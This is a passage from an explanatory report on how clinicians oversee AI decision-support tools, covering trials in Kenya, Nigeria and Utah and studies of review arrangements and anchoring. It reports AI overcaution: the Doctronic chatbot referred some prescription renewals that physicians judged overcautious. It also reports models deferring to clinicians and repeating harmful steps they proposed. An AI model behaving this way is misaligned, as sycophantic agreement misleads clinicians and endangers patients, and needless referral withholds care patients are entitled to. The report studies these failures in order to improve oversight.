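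| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Appropriate overrides per 100 alerts | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 52.6% | 53% | 28 | 25 |
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 71 | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 9 | 69 |

Overall, the overrides barely met the condition. Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but the allergy overrides were nearly always right and the kidney overrides nearly always wrong. A likely reason is that clinicians have information about allergies that isn't in the record. Allergy lists often include old or minor reactions, and a patient can tell the clinician that she has since taken the drug without trouble. But a patient can't feel how well her kidneys clear a drug, and the blood test that measures it is already in the record.

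Alert fatigue pushes c and h towards each other. A doctor who dismisses 95% of alerts without reading them dismisses right and wrong alerts at the same rate, so c and h are both 95%. If 60% of the alerts are wrong, she makes errors on 41% of them, compared with 60% if she obeyed them all, which may be why the habit seems harmless. But the hospital could reduce errors slightly further, to 40%, by switching the alerts off.

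Whether clinicians accept an alert seems to depend more on how many they receive than on how busy they are. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in a visit. Repeated reminders for the same patient also reduced acceptance. A developer who adds an alert therefore has to consider how it will affect acceptance of all the others.

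### AI Consult

The developers of AI Consult faced this trade-off with an LLM, which can raise concerns about almost anything. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool into its electronic record. The tool's users are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of medical education and an internship but aren't doctors.

In the first version of the system, clinicians pressed a button when they wanted advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed the records of 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used it and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians adopted at least part of that advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), yet they acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Their overrides were therefore worse than random, since they rejected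 78% of the beneficial advice but only 42% of the potentially harmful advice.

The gap may reflect inertia more than judgement. A later audit of the advice that reviewers had called a major safety concern found that in most cases the LLM had failed to object to something, such as a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician "follows" such advice by keeping her plan, while good advice usually requires her to change it.

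Clinicians also had some sound reasons to ignore the tool. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) interviewed Penda's staff about the same version in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Staff said the tool sometimes recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya, sometimes departed from national guidelines, and had mistaken a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Some used it only for difficult cases.

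### Triggers and traffic lights

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which runs without the clinician pressing a button. Whenever she finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to another, the software sends everything she has entered so far to GPT-4o. The answer takes under three seconds on average. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

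The answer appears as one of three colours:

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow bell | Moderate concern | Open it if she wants to |
| Red pop-up | Possible serious harm | Read and acknowledge it, then change the plan or leave it |

Even the green tick has a purpose. Without it, clinicians kept waiting in case an alert was on its way.

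Penda set the thresholds mainly by giving the model examples of what deserved each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert. At first, many gaps in the patient's history did too. Korom and colleagues write that the missing details were reasonable to want, but that acting on all of these alerts would have required too big a change in how Penda's clinicians recorded histories. The team therefore made the threshold more lenient. It also stopped the tool from flagging missing information that Penda doesn't routinely collect. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of alerts about missing blood pressure in children.

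This was a sensible way to limit alert fatigue, but it also means that the tool gives less warning of gaps in the history, which the model can't fill but the clinician can, by asking the patient. A green tick means that the model found no serious problem in what the clinician typed, but she could easily take it to mean that she has asked enough.

### The study of 39,849 visits

Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in early 2025. At first, they often ignored it. About 35–40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, nearly the same as in the comparison group, for whom the software ran invisibly. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the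 others.

To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment, or roughly one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. OpenAI funded the study and conducted it with Penda.

The raters judged what the clinicians had written, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the 32% improvement in history-taking may therefore come from clinicians recording answers they would have obtained anyway. The improvement in treatment is harder to explain this way, since writing a longer note doesn't correct a wrong prescription. But the raters often disagreed about treatment.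 When two of them scored the same visit on a five-point scale, their scores differed by more than a point a third of the time.

Eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Visits took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

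### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later, larger test of patients' outcomes, run between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

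Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the change was not significant. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does, which limits how much better decisions can improve outcomes.

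As in the earlier study, the notes improved. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians was more likely to rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. But clinicians in the two groups prescribed antibiotics correctly about equally often and diagnosed and treated high blood pressure at similar rates.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, neutral in 4.0% and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, followed it partly in 57.3% and rejected it in 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of these decisions justified.

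The 28.4% is the share of all 1,000 decisions that were justified, including decisions to follow the advice, so it doesn't measure how often overrides were right. Clinicians rejected the advice only 232 times, so they had followed it at least in part in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions. The panel presumably thought that in most of those 484 they should have followed more of it.

The panel rated 82 pieces of advice as neutral or worse. Even if clinicians rejected all of them, their other 150 rejections (65%) were of advice that the panel considered safe and appropriate. By that standard, the overrides don't meet the condition, though rejecting such advice isn't always a mistake, because a safe and appropriate test may still not be worth the patient's money.

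### What a panel can see in the notes

The physicians on the panel had not met the patients. Suppose AI Consult shows a red alert because a patient's blood pressure is high and the clinician hasn't added a drug. The clinician knows that the patient has stopped taking one of her tablets because of the cost, so he finds her a cheaper version and writes "continue current treatment". A reader of that note would call his decision unjustified, though it was better than adding a drug.

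If such cases were common, they could change the conclusion. On the assumption most favourable to the clinicians, that they rejected all 82 pieces of doubtful advice, most of their rejections would be right if only 35 of the other 150 had a good unrecorded reason. The French comparison of GPs' notes with transcripts showed that clinicians leave things out of notes. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge in their study of the first version that they couldn't know what clinicians had in mind but hadn't yet written down.

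Sometimes the clinician's note contains the reason for an override. One clinician told Korom and colleagues that the tool gave him red alerts for prescribing injections even after he had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. A panel reading that note could recognise the override as a good one.

In a study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) compared the judgements of physicians who saw the patients with those of physicians who read the notes. Community health workers at two clinics interviewed patients, wrote a care plan, and revised it after feedback from an LLM. A physician then examined each patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. For 59 patients, academic physicians rated the same plans from the written records.

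In these 59 cases, the academic physicians, who had not met the patients, found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the LLM's feedback reduced this by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met the patients found errors in 93% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced this by only 4 points, a reduction that could be due to chance. The researchers picked these cases because the ratings were especially bad or had changed a lot, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary visits. But both groups judged the same plans, and only the academic physicians saw a clear improvement.

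Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians gave them more credit for this than the treating physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the treating physicians may have learned from the patients that more treatment wouldn't work or wasn't what they had come for. But the academic physicians also had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. The study can't separate these explanations.

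The Nigerian data also provide a test of overrides that doesn't depend on a panel of readers. The researchers had GPT-5 classify each of the LLM's suggestions as helpful if it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the treating physician's, and unhelpful otherwise. Each patient's feedback contained an average of 1.98 helpful suggestions and 1.32 unhelpful ones. Health workers rejected 66% of the unhelpful suggestions and 63% of the helpful ones. Their c and h were almost equal, as they would be for someone who rejected suggestions at random, even though they had just spoken to the patients.

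Accepting every recommendation would have brought the plans closer to the physicians', at least by a simple count that weights a change of antibiotic the same as advice to drink more water. A health worker may occasionally have been right to reject a recommendation because she knew something that the patient didn't repeat to the physician. But the researchers had told patients to repeat everything, so this probably explains few of the rejections.

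## Can a clinician check a case without having spoken to the patient?

In the Nigerian study, academic physicians who had never met the patients rated the care plans quite differently from physicians who had. Under asynchronous oversight, every reviewer checks cases without having met the patient. This arrangement is attractive because it lets software interview patients at any hour.

### How g-AMIE divides the work

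In g-AMIE, which Google published in July 2025, three agents (copies of an LLM with separate instructions) work on a case before the physician sees it. The first interviews the patient by text. Like AMIE, it asks questions that help distinguish between possible diagnoses. It ends by giving the patient a summary to correct.

g-AMIE's rule against individual medical advice covers any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. Patients often ask for exactly that, and an LLM trained to be helpful may oblige. A second agent therefore screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice. When one simulated patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

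The third agent writes up the conversation as a SOAP note, a standard format with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (possible diagnoses) and plan. It also drafts a message to the patient with the likely diagnosis and next steps.

The physician then opens the "clinician cockpit", a screen that shows the full transcript beside the note and the message. She can edit everything except the transcript. When she has finished, she either sends the message or asks the patient to have a follow-up consultation. Google designed the screen with ten physicians, all of whom wanted access to the transcript.

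### Sixty simulated cases

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* tested this arrangement on 60 invented cases. An actor played each patient three times: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants are not doctors, but they diagnose and treat patients, often with some supervision from a doctor. The human interviewers, like g-AMIE, had to withhold advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Experienced primary care doctors reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. Other doctors, who had the answer key, rated the results.

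| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

For each case, the case writers listed ten warning symptoms they considered important to ask about. The researchers point out that even a very good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten, so 100% isn't the right benchmark for the 64.2% figure.

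The comparison also put the human clinicians at a disadvantage. Medical schools teach doctors to form a diagnosis as they take the history, but these doctors had to take it by typing, without telling the patient what they thought. Even so, 15% of the early-career doctors' interviews definitely contained medical advice, compared with none of g-AMIE's. Neither the interviewers nor the reviewers had training in this way of working. Stutz and Harris (2025) say in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the study probably underestimates clinicians considerably for this reason. Both work at Google, which paid for the study.

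The patients were actors with scripts, and the whole consultation took place in text. g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is well behind current models, so a new version would probably take a better history. It's less clear that the reviewers would do better.

### What the reviewers added

The reviewers sent g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases, often after editing it. Their edits to the case improved the diagnoses in four cases, made them worse in 13 and left their quality unchanged in the other 43. These numbers are small, and a split of 13 to four is only slightly more uneven than chance could easily produce.

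Edits improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 cases, presumably because there was more to correct. The researchers suggest that regression towards the mean may explain part of the difference. A note that gets an unusually high rating the first time tends to get a lower one the second time, even if the edits did no harm.

Reviewers made many edits for reasons other than diagnostic accuracy. They often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons given for each diagnosis. g-AMIE also sometimes left out instructions to seek more urgent care when the case required them, and reviewers added these. Edits to the management plan tended to improve the follow-up arrangements but worsen the choice of tests.

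The doctors with the answer key thought the reviewer had made an appropriate decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought she hadn't edited the message properly, and in 6.7% they thought there was too little information. Some of this is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors, made worse because the cases weren't set in a particular clinic with a known range of tests. But the results make it hard to believe that a physician's signature guarantees the quality of the advice.

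Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a whole consultation by text. This comparison is rough because the consultations came from an earlier study with different doctors. Typing is also slower than talking, so the saving over an ordinary spoken visit may well be smaller. The seven reviewers interviewed afterwards described the editing as mentally demanding.

### What a transcript can reveal

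A reviewer with a transcript can catch some errors that a reader of the note alone can't. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right of the abdomen when writing its note, and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer could look for the missing symptom in the transcript. The researchers report that reviewers consistently corrected mistakes of this kind.

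Other errors leave less evidence, or none:

| What went wrong | What the transcript contains | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The note misreports the conversation | The patient's own words | Comparing the two |
| Nobody asked an important question | No such question | Noticing the gap, then asking the patient |
| The patient gave a vague answer and nobody followed it up | The vague answer | Asking the patient again |
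| The patient gave a false or incomplete answer | An answer that looks fine | Another source, or a better conversation |
| The patient looked or sounded ill | Nothing, if the interview was in text | Seeing or hearing the patient |

Suppose g-AMIE interviews the woman who has stopped taking one of her two blood-pressure drugs. It asks what medicines she is on, and she types the names of both. A careful reviewer could see that g-AMIE didn't ask whether she takes them every day, but still wouldn't know the answer.

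Noticing the gap takes some effort, because reviewers have to think of the question themselves. g-AMIE makes this easier for some topics. Its note has fixed headings for drugs, allergies and social history, and it writes "N/A" under any heading the conversation didn't cover. But no heading covers missed doses or what the patient can afford, so the drug heading would list her two drugs and look complete.

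If g-AMIE does ask whether she takes both tablets daily, she might type "yes" because she is embarrassed about the money. The transcript would then mislead the reviewer, because it would contain a false answer to the right question. A doctor in the room might have noticed her hesitate, although patients hide things from doctors in person too. A reviewer reading typed text could not. The 60 cases can't show how often this would happen, because the patients were played by actors who had no secrets of their own to keep.

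The other big thing a clinician misses by not speaking to the patient is how the patient looks and sounds. A man who types "a bit short of breath" may be unable to finish a sentence aloud. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) presents AI co-clinician, a system that talks to patients by live video and uses what it sees and hears. In 20 simulated cases that required looking and listening, its diagnoses and plans were close in quality to those of primary care doctors, though it had weaknesses in physical examination. The researchers conclude that text-only tests don't capture the difficulty of a consultation. They think such systems are safest when a doctor also takes part in the conversation.

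A video recording would give the later reviewer some of what a transcript leaves out, but watching all of it would take as long as the visit did. If software picked out the important moments, the reviewer would depend on the software to recognise them.

### Contacting the patient

Contacting the patient can fill most of these gaps, and the cockpit allowed for this. A reviewer who thought g-AMIE's findings had too little support could decline to send the message and request a follow-up consultation instead. Reviewers did this in four of g-AMIE's 60 cases and in 12 of the early-career doctors' cases.

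The low figure for g-AMIE may partly reflect how few options reviewers had. Several wanted something between approving the message and arranging another consultation, such as phoning the patient, ordering a blood test first or calling an ambulance. The researchers accept that reviewers might have decided differently if they could have collected information directly from the patient. Some reviewers said they would always want to verify certain warning symptoms themselves.

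How often a reviewer can contact patients and still save time depends on how long each contact takes. Suppose a full text consultation takes ten minutes of a doctor's time and a review takes six, in line with the 40% saving. If she also gives a full consultation to the four patients in 60 whom the reviewers called back, her average rises to 6.7 minutes. If she does so for 40% of her patients, it reaches ten minutes and the saving is gone. A two-minute phone call to every patient would bring the average to only eight. A short call would often be enough to establish facts like missed tablets, so the lack of an option between a review alone and a full consultation could matter a good deal.

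The timing of the contact matters too. Brodeur and colleagues mention a stricter design, used by the French health company Alan for its chatbot Mo, in which a physician has to rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. The physician can also edit a reply or take over the conversation, and so can get a question answered while the patient is still there. This design requires a doctor to be available whenever a patient is chatting, which g-AMIE's designers wanted to avoid.

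### Doctors who wouldn't sign

In another set of simulations, doctors contacted the patient every time. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on the Shared CAIRE project, in which 21 British hospital doctors each handled three cases. They decided whether to start a patient on insulin or, in obstetrics, whether to advise a caesarean. The AI was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had written in advance, and actors played the patients.

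The project compared six arrangements. One had no AI. In three others, the software gave the doctor a recommendation, relevant information, or both, and the doctor then talked to the patient as usual. In the remaining two, the AI had already talked to the patient:

- **Approval:** The AI and the patient had agreed on a decision. The doctor could sign it off or reject it and arrange a consultation.
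- **Preparation:** The doctor received the transcript and the AI's recommendation, then saw the patient and made the decision with her.

Every doctor given the approval arrangement chose to bring the patient in. One explained that the patient and the AI seemed to have made the decision already, although "we needed more information". The 21 doctors handled 63 cases, and actors took part in 53 of them, none under the approval arrangement, so probably only about ten cases used it.

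Ten refusals out of ten is still far more than g-AMIE's four in 60. This is partly because Shared CAIRE's researchers had deliberately made some of the AI's advice wrong or too simple. The decisions also depended heavily on what the patient wanted. One obstetric patient had been through a traumatic birth, and doctors complained that the software's advice ignored it. g-AMIE's reviewers could rewrite the message, which often proposed only tests or a referral, whereas Shared CAIRE's doctors had to accept or reject a decision about major treatment. Fear of blame is a less convincing explanation for the gap. The doctors in Shared CAIRE all expected to be liable for any harm, but Google had also told its reviewers to act as if they were responsible for the outcome.

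These doctors also had no other patients waiting, so they could call the patient in without falling behind. If they had had 30 more cases to review before lunch, some might have signed off without doing so.

In the preparation arrangement, doctors found the transcripts wordy, and one said she would probably have to repeat the conversation anyway so that the patient felt heard. When the AI wrongly recommended insulin to a pregnant woman, the doctor felt that a patient who arrived expecting insulin would make the job harder, because the doctor would first have to talk her out of it. This supports g-AMIE's rule against giving advice during the interview, since the reviewer can then change the plan without having to retract anything the patient has heard.

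### Supervising people

Doctors already approve plans for patients they haven't seen, co-signing prescriptions, tests and referrals that nurse practitioners or junior doctors propose. Depending on the state, a nurse practitioner in the United States may practise independently, under a written agreement with a physician that can include chart reviews, or under closer direction. g-AMIE's designers compare their arrangement to the written agreement. In interviews about the cockpit, they asked physicians to think of the AI as a resident (a doctor in training) who texts before completing a visit.

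Asynchronous oversight differs from supervising a resident, who has examined the patient and can tell her supervisor things that g-AMIE can't. If the supervisor asks whether the patient looked ill, she can answer, and if she forgot to ask about his tablets, she can go back into the room. Reviewers couldn't use the cockpit to have g-AMIE ask the patient another question, though that feature seems easy to add.

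A supervisor also learns her trainees' habits. After a few months she may know that one of them takes excellent histories but never asks about alcohol, and she can check for that. Reviewers could learn an AI's habits in the same way, perhaps faster, since it interviews far more patients than any trainee, but a model update could suddenly change those habits. Supervision is also meant to improve a trainee's work so that she needs less supervision. When a reviewer corrects one of g-AMIE's notes, later notes improve only if the developers use the correction.

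The g-AMIE researchers found no standard protocol for human supervision, and practice varies between countries, workplaces and individual supervisors, so there is no proven standard that software could adopt.

### Results from Utah

The nearest thing to a live test in 2026 is the first stage of the Doctronic pilot, in which a physician reviews each prescription renewal after the chatbot has questioned the patient. The task is much narrower than g-AMIE's, because another clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

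| What the AI did | Requests | What the physician thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | Agreed with 655 and wanted more information for 65 |
| Referred the case to a physician | 280 | Agreed with 193 and found 87 overcautious |

The 65 cases show that a reviewer can detect missing information without speaking to anyone. In these cases the physicians wanted information such as a laboratory result to confirm that the renewal was appropriate. A doctor who knows that a drug requires regular blood tests will notice when there isn't a recent one.

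The 655 agreements are much weaker evidence that nothing was missing, because the physicians judged from the information the AI had gathered. Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewals require "reassessment and clinical decision-making", including checks for side effects and new drug interactions.

Doctors also often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. In its memorandum on whether Doctronic should need access to patients' health records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy weighed the benefits of access against what clinicians ordinarily know when they renew a prescription. A chatbot that asks about eight topics may obtain more information than a busy practice that approves the request from a list, but the published results don't compare the two.

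The reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review. If the independent reviewers read the same files, they can find out whether Doctronic's physicians were too lenient, but not whether the files were accurate. To check the files, they would have to phone some of the patients whose renewals everyone had approved and ask what they were taking.

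Utah is extending the approach. By October 2026 a fourth company, August AI, had a pilot and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Nolla Health's acne pilot is limited to one year and to mild or moderate cases, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). It is in one respect better suited to this kind of review, because much of the evidence for acne is on the patient's face and a doctor who has the scan can see it herself. The doctor would still need the patient to say whether she might be pregnant, because pregnancy rules out some acne drugs.

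Some companies have chosen not to have a clinician review every output. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) draw on more than 350,000 conversations between patients and an AI coach used between therapy sessions. They argue that reviewing every output fails at that scale and may reduce safety, because people are poor at staying vigilant. Their system relies on preventive design and automatic monitoring during conversations, and clinicians continuously evaluate its performance. Several of them work for the company that runs the coach, and they base their case against universal review on earlier vigilance research, not on a comparison of the two approaches. A coach also has less need for a clinician's approval than a prescriber does, because its conversations don't produce prescriptions.

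## Which ways of organising the work make checking more effective?

Telling doctors to try harder won't help much if people can't stay vigilant over thousands of outputs. A hospital can instead change when the doctor sees the software's advice, whether the software receives her opinion before giving advice, what happens when her opinion differs from the advice, and which cases she reviews. Researchers have tested most of these changes, usually on written cases that contain every fact the doctor needs.

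### Who gives an opinion first

A doctor who sees the software's diagnosis before forming her own may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If she writes down her own diagnosis first, she can compare the two.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors, more than half of them still in training, consult an AI model either before or after answering clinical vignettes. Each doctor had an hour for up to six vignettes and used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to work as a collaborator. One group pasted in each case and read the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted in the case with their answers. The model then produced its own analysis and a table of agreements and disagreements,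 and the doctors could revise their answers.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% | Not measured separately |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 11.5 minutes |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 10.5 minutes |
| AI alone | 87% | |

The 3-point difference between seeing the AI's analysis first and committing to an answer first could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did about 9 points better, which is less likely to be chance. Anchoring could still do harm, because the model in this trial was usually right, and anchoring on a good adviser improves the answer. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order protects better against wrong advice. That protection is the main reason to have doctors commit to an answer first.

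When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of the rise may come from taking a second look.

Answering before seeing the recommendation took doctors about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half once the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure. That is a lot in a 15-minute visit, but it gives the hospital a record of what each doctor would have decided alone. The hospital needs that record to calculate how often they adopt good advice or resist bad advice.

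### A second opinion that has seen the first

Whether the doctor or the model goes first affects the model's answers too. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that when the model received the doctor's three diagnoses first, its own list contained all of them 48% of the time, even though it was instructed to disregard them. When it hadn't received them, the figure was 3%.

Suppose a doctor has diagnosed a pulled muscle in a patient who has a blood clot in the lung. A model that reads only the case might suggest a clot. If the model reads the doctor's diagnosis before answering and ranks a pulled muscle as most likely, the doctor has two opinions in favour of the wrong answer, and the second is partly based on the first.

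Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a clinician's notes change AI recommendations on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, counting each reasoning level of a model separately, and ran each case 20 times. Each model analysed the case alone and then with notes from a simulated clinician. Expert notes included the right diagnosis among several. Misleading notes left it out and proposed next steps that an inexperienced doctor might choose, many of them harmful.

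Expert notes raised the share of the models' lists that included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and misleading notes lowered it by 5.4. The gain is weak evidence of a model's value as a check, because the expert already had the right diagnosis and the model could improve by copying it. A check is needed when the clinician is wrong, and in those cases the clinician's notes made most of the models worse. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

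The models also repeated harmful steps that the clinician had proposed. On average, 58% of the mildly harmful steps and 32% of the potentially fatal ones appeared in at least one of a model's 20 runs, but only 5% of the potentially fatal steps appeared in more than half of the runs. A hospital could therefore run the model several times and keep only the steps that appear in most runs. This uses computing time instead of the doctor's time, though in the study it also removed about a fifth of the expert's good suggestions.

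A simpler remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. Misleading notes lowered GPT-5's rate of including the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding a sentence that said the clinician wasn't confident in her reasoning reversed that drop, and the model still benefited from expert notes. But the added sentence didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps. A doctor who is confidently wrong won't type such a sentence, so the software would have to add it for everyone.

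Arguing with the model is a poor way for clinicians to test a diagnosis. GPT-4o dropped its wrong diagnosis every time a simulated clinician argued for the right one, but it also dropped the right diagnosis 97% of the time when she argued for a plausible wrong one. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, which makes it almost worthless as evidence that the clinician is right. GPT-5 with reasoning switched to her diagnosis about 27% of the time when she was right and 6% when she was wrong. Its agreement is better evidence, with a ratio of roughly 4, but it usually kept its wrong diagnosis when she tried to correct it.

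Newer models may be less influenced by a doctor's answer. But with any model, the software could store the doctor's answer, have the model analyse the case without it, and then show her both answers. Neither group in the trial by Everett and colleagues worked this way, since either the doctor had seen the model's answer or the model had been given hers.

### Whether both miss the same cases

Two opinions formed separately can still be wrong about the same patients. In this invented example, a doctor and a model are each wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer:

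| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors | Model mostly copies the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| Only the doctor wrong | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| Only the model wrong | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| Both right | 810 | 850 | 880 |
| Cases in which they agree | 82% | 90% | 96% |

If the errors are independent, the model is also wrong in 10 of the doctor's 100 errors, so it disagrees with her in the other 90 and gives her a chance to reconsider. If it mostly copies her, it disagrees in only 20. The model is 90% accurate in all three columns, so you can't tell the cases apart by accuracy. The model that agrees with the doctor most often catches the fewest of her errors, so a hospital that aimed for high agreement could end up choosing it.

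Independence also creates more work. It produces 180 disagreements per 1,000 cases instead of 40, and in half of them the doctor was right. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 15 hours.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure how often doctors and a model err on the same cases before adopting the model. The hospital would record doctors' diagnoses and plans without AI, run the model on the same information, score both against a reference answer and count the cases in each of the table's four combinations. An independent second clinician would settle later disagreements. In the paper's example, doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases, the model in 7.5% and both in 1.5%, about twice the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent.

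This kind of overlap is likely because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently developed versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists and the model also tended to fail on the same slides.

The audit needs many cases. If a hospital rejected any pair whose shared errors might exceed 1.2 times the chance level, a pair with independent errors would pass 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A looser limit would need fewer cases, but experts would still have to decide the right answer for each one. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind using a hospital's own cases.

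The reference answer also has to come from more than the chart. Otherwise the audit would count both the doctor and the model as right about the woman who has stopped taking one of her blood-pressure drugs. To find such errors, the hospital would have to contact some of the patients.

### A traffic light on the advice

Prompts to think harder have had mixed results. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which medical students who learned "cognitive forcing", a way of deliberately questioning their first impressions, made no fewer diagnostic errors. Prompts may work better if they indicate which advice to doubt.

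Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such a prompt in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the vignettes. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw a nudge that combined ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests with a coloured light for each recommendation.

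According to the trial's registration, three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average set the colour:

| Colour | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

In one trial, doctors who were shown a nudge made up of an accuracy figure and a light scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw neither, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. Sessions were planned to last about 75 minutes for both groups, so the nudge didn't require a longer session. The trial can't separate the effect of the figure from that of the light, because no group saw only one of them.

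The light gives a second opinion from three models. Planted errors are an easy test of that opinion because the researchers wrote them, so the models had no particular tendency to make them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 may rate the answer highly because it would give the same one, and the other two models may make the same error. The doctor could then see a reassuring colour beside wrong advice. A trial that used ChatGPT's natural errors would show how much of the 7.6 points remains.

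Like an explanation computed from the record, the light also can't reflect a fact that the record lacks.

### Telling doctors who is responsible

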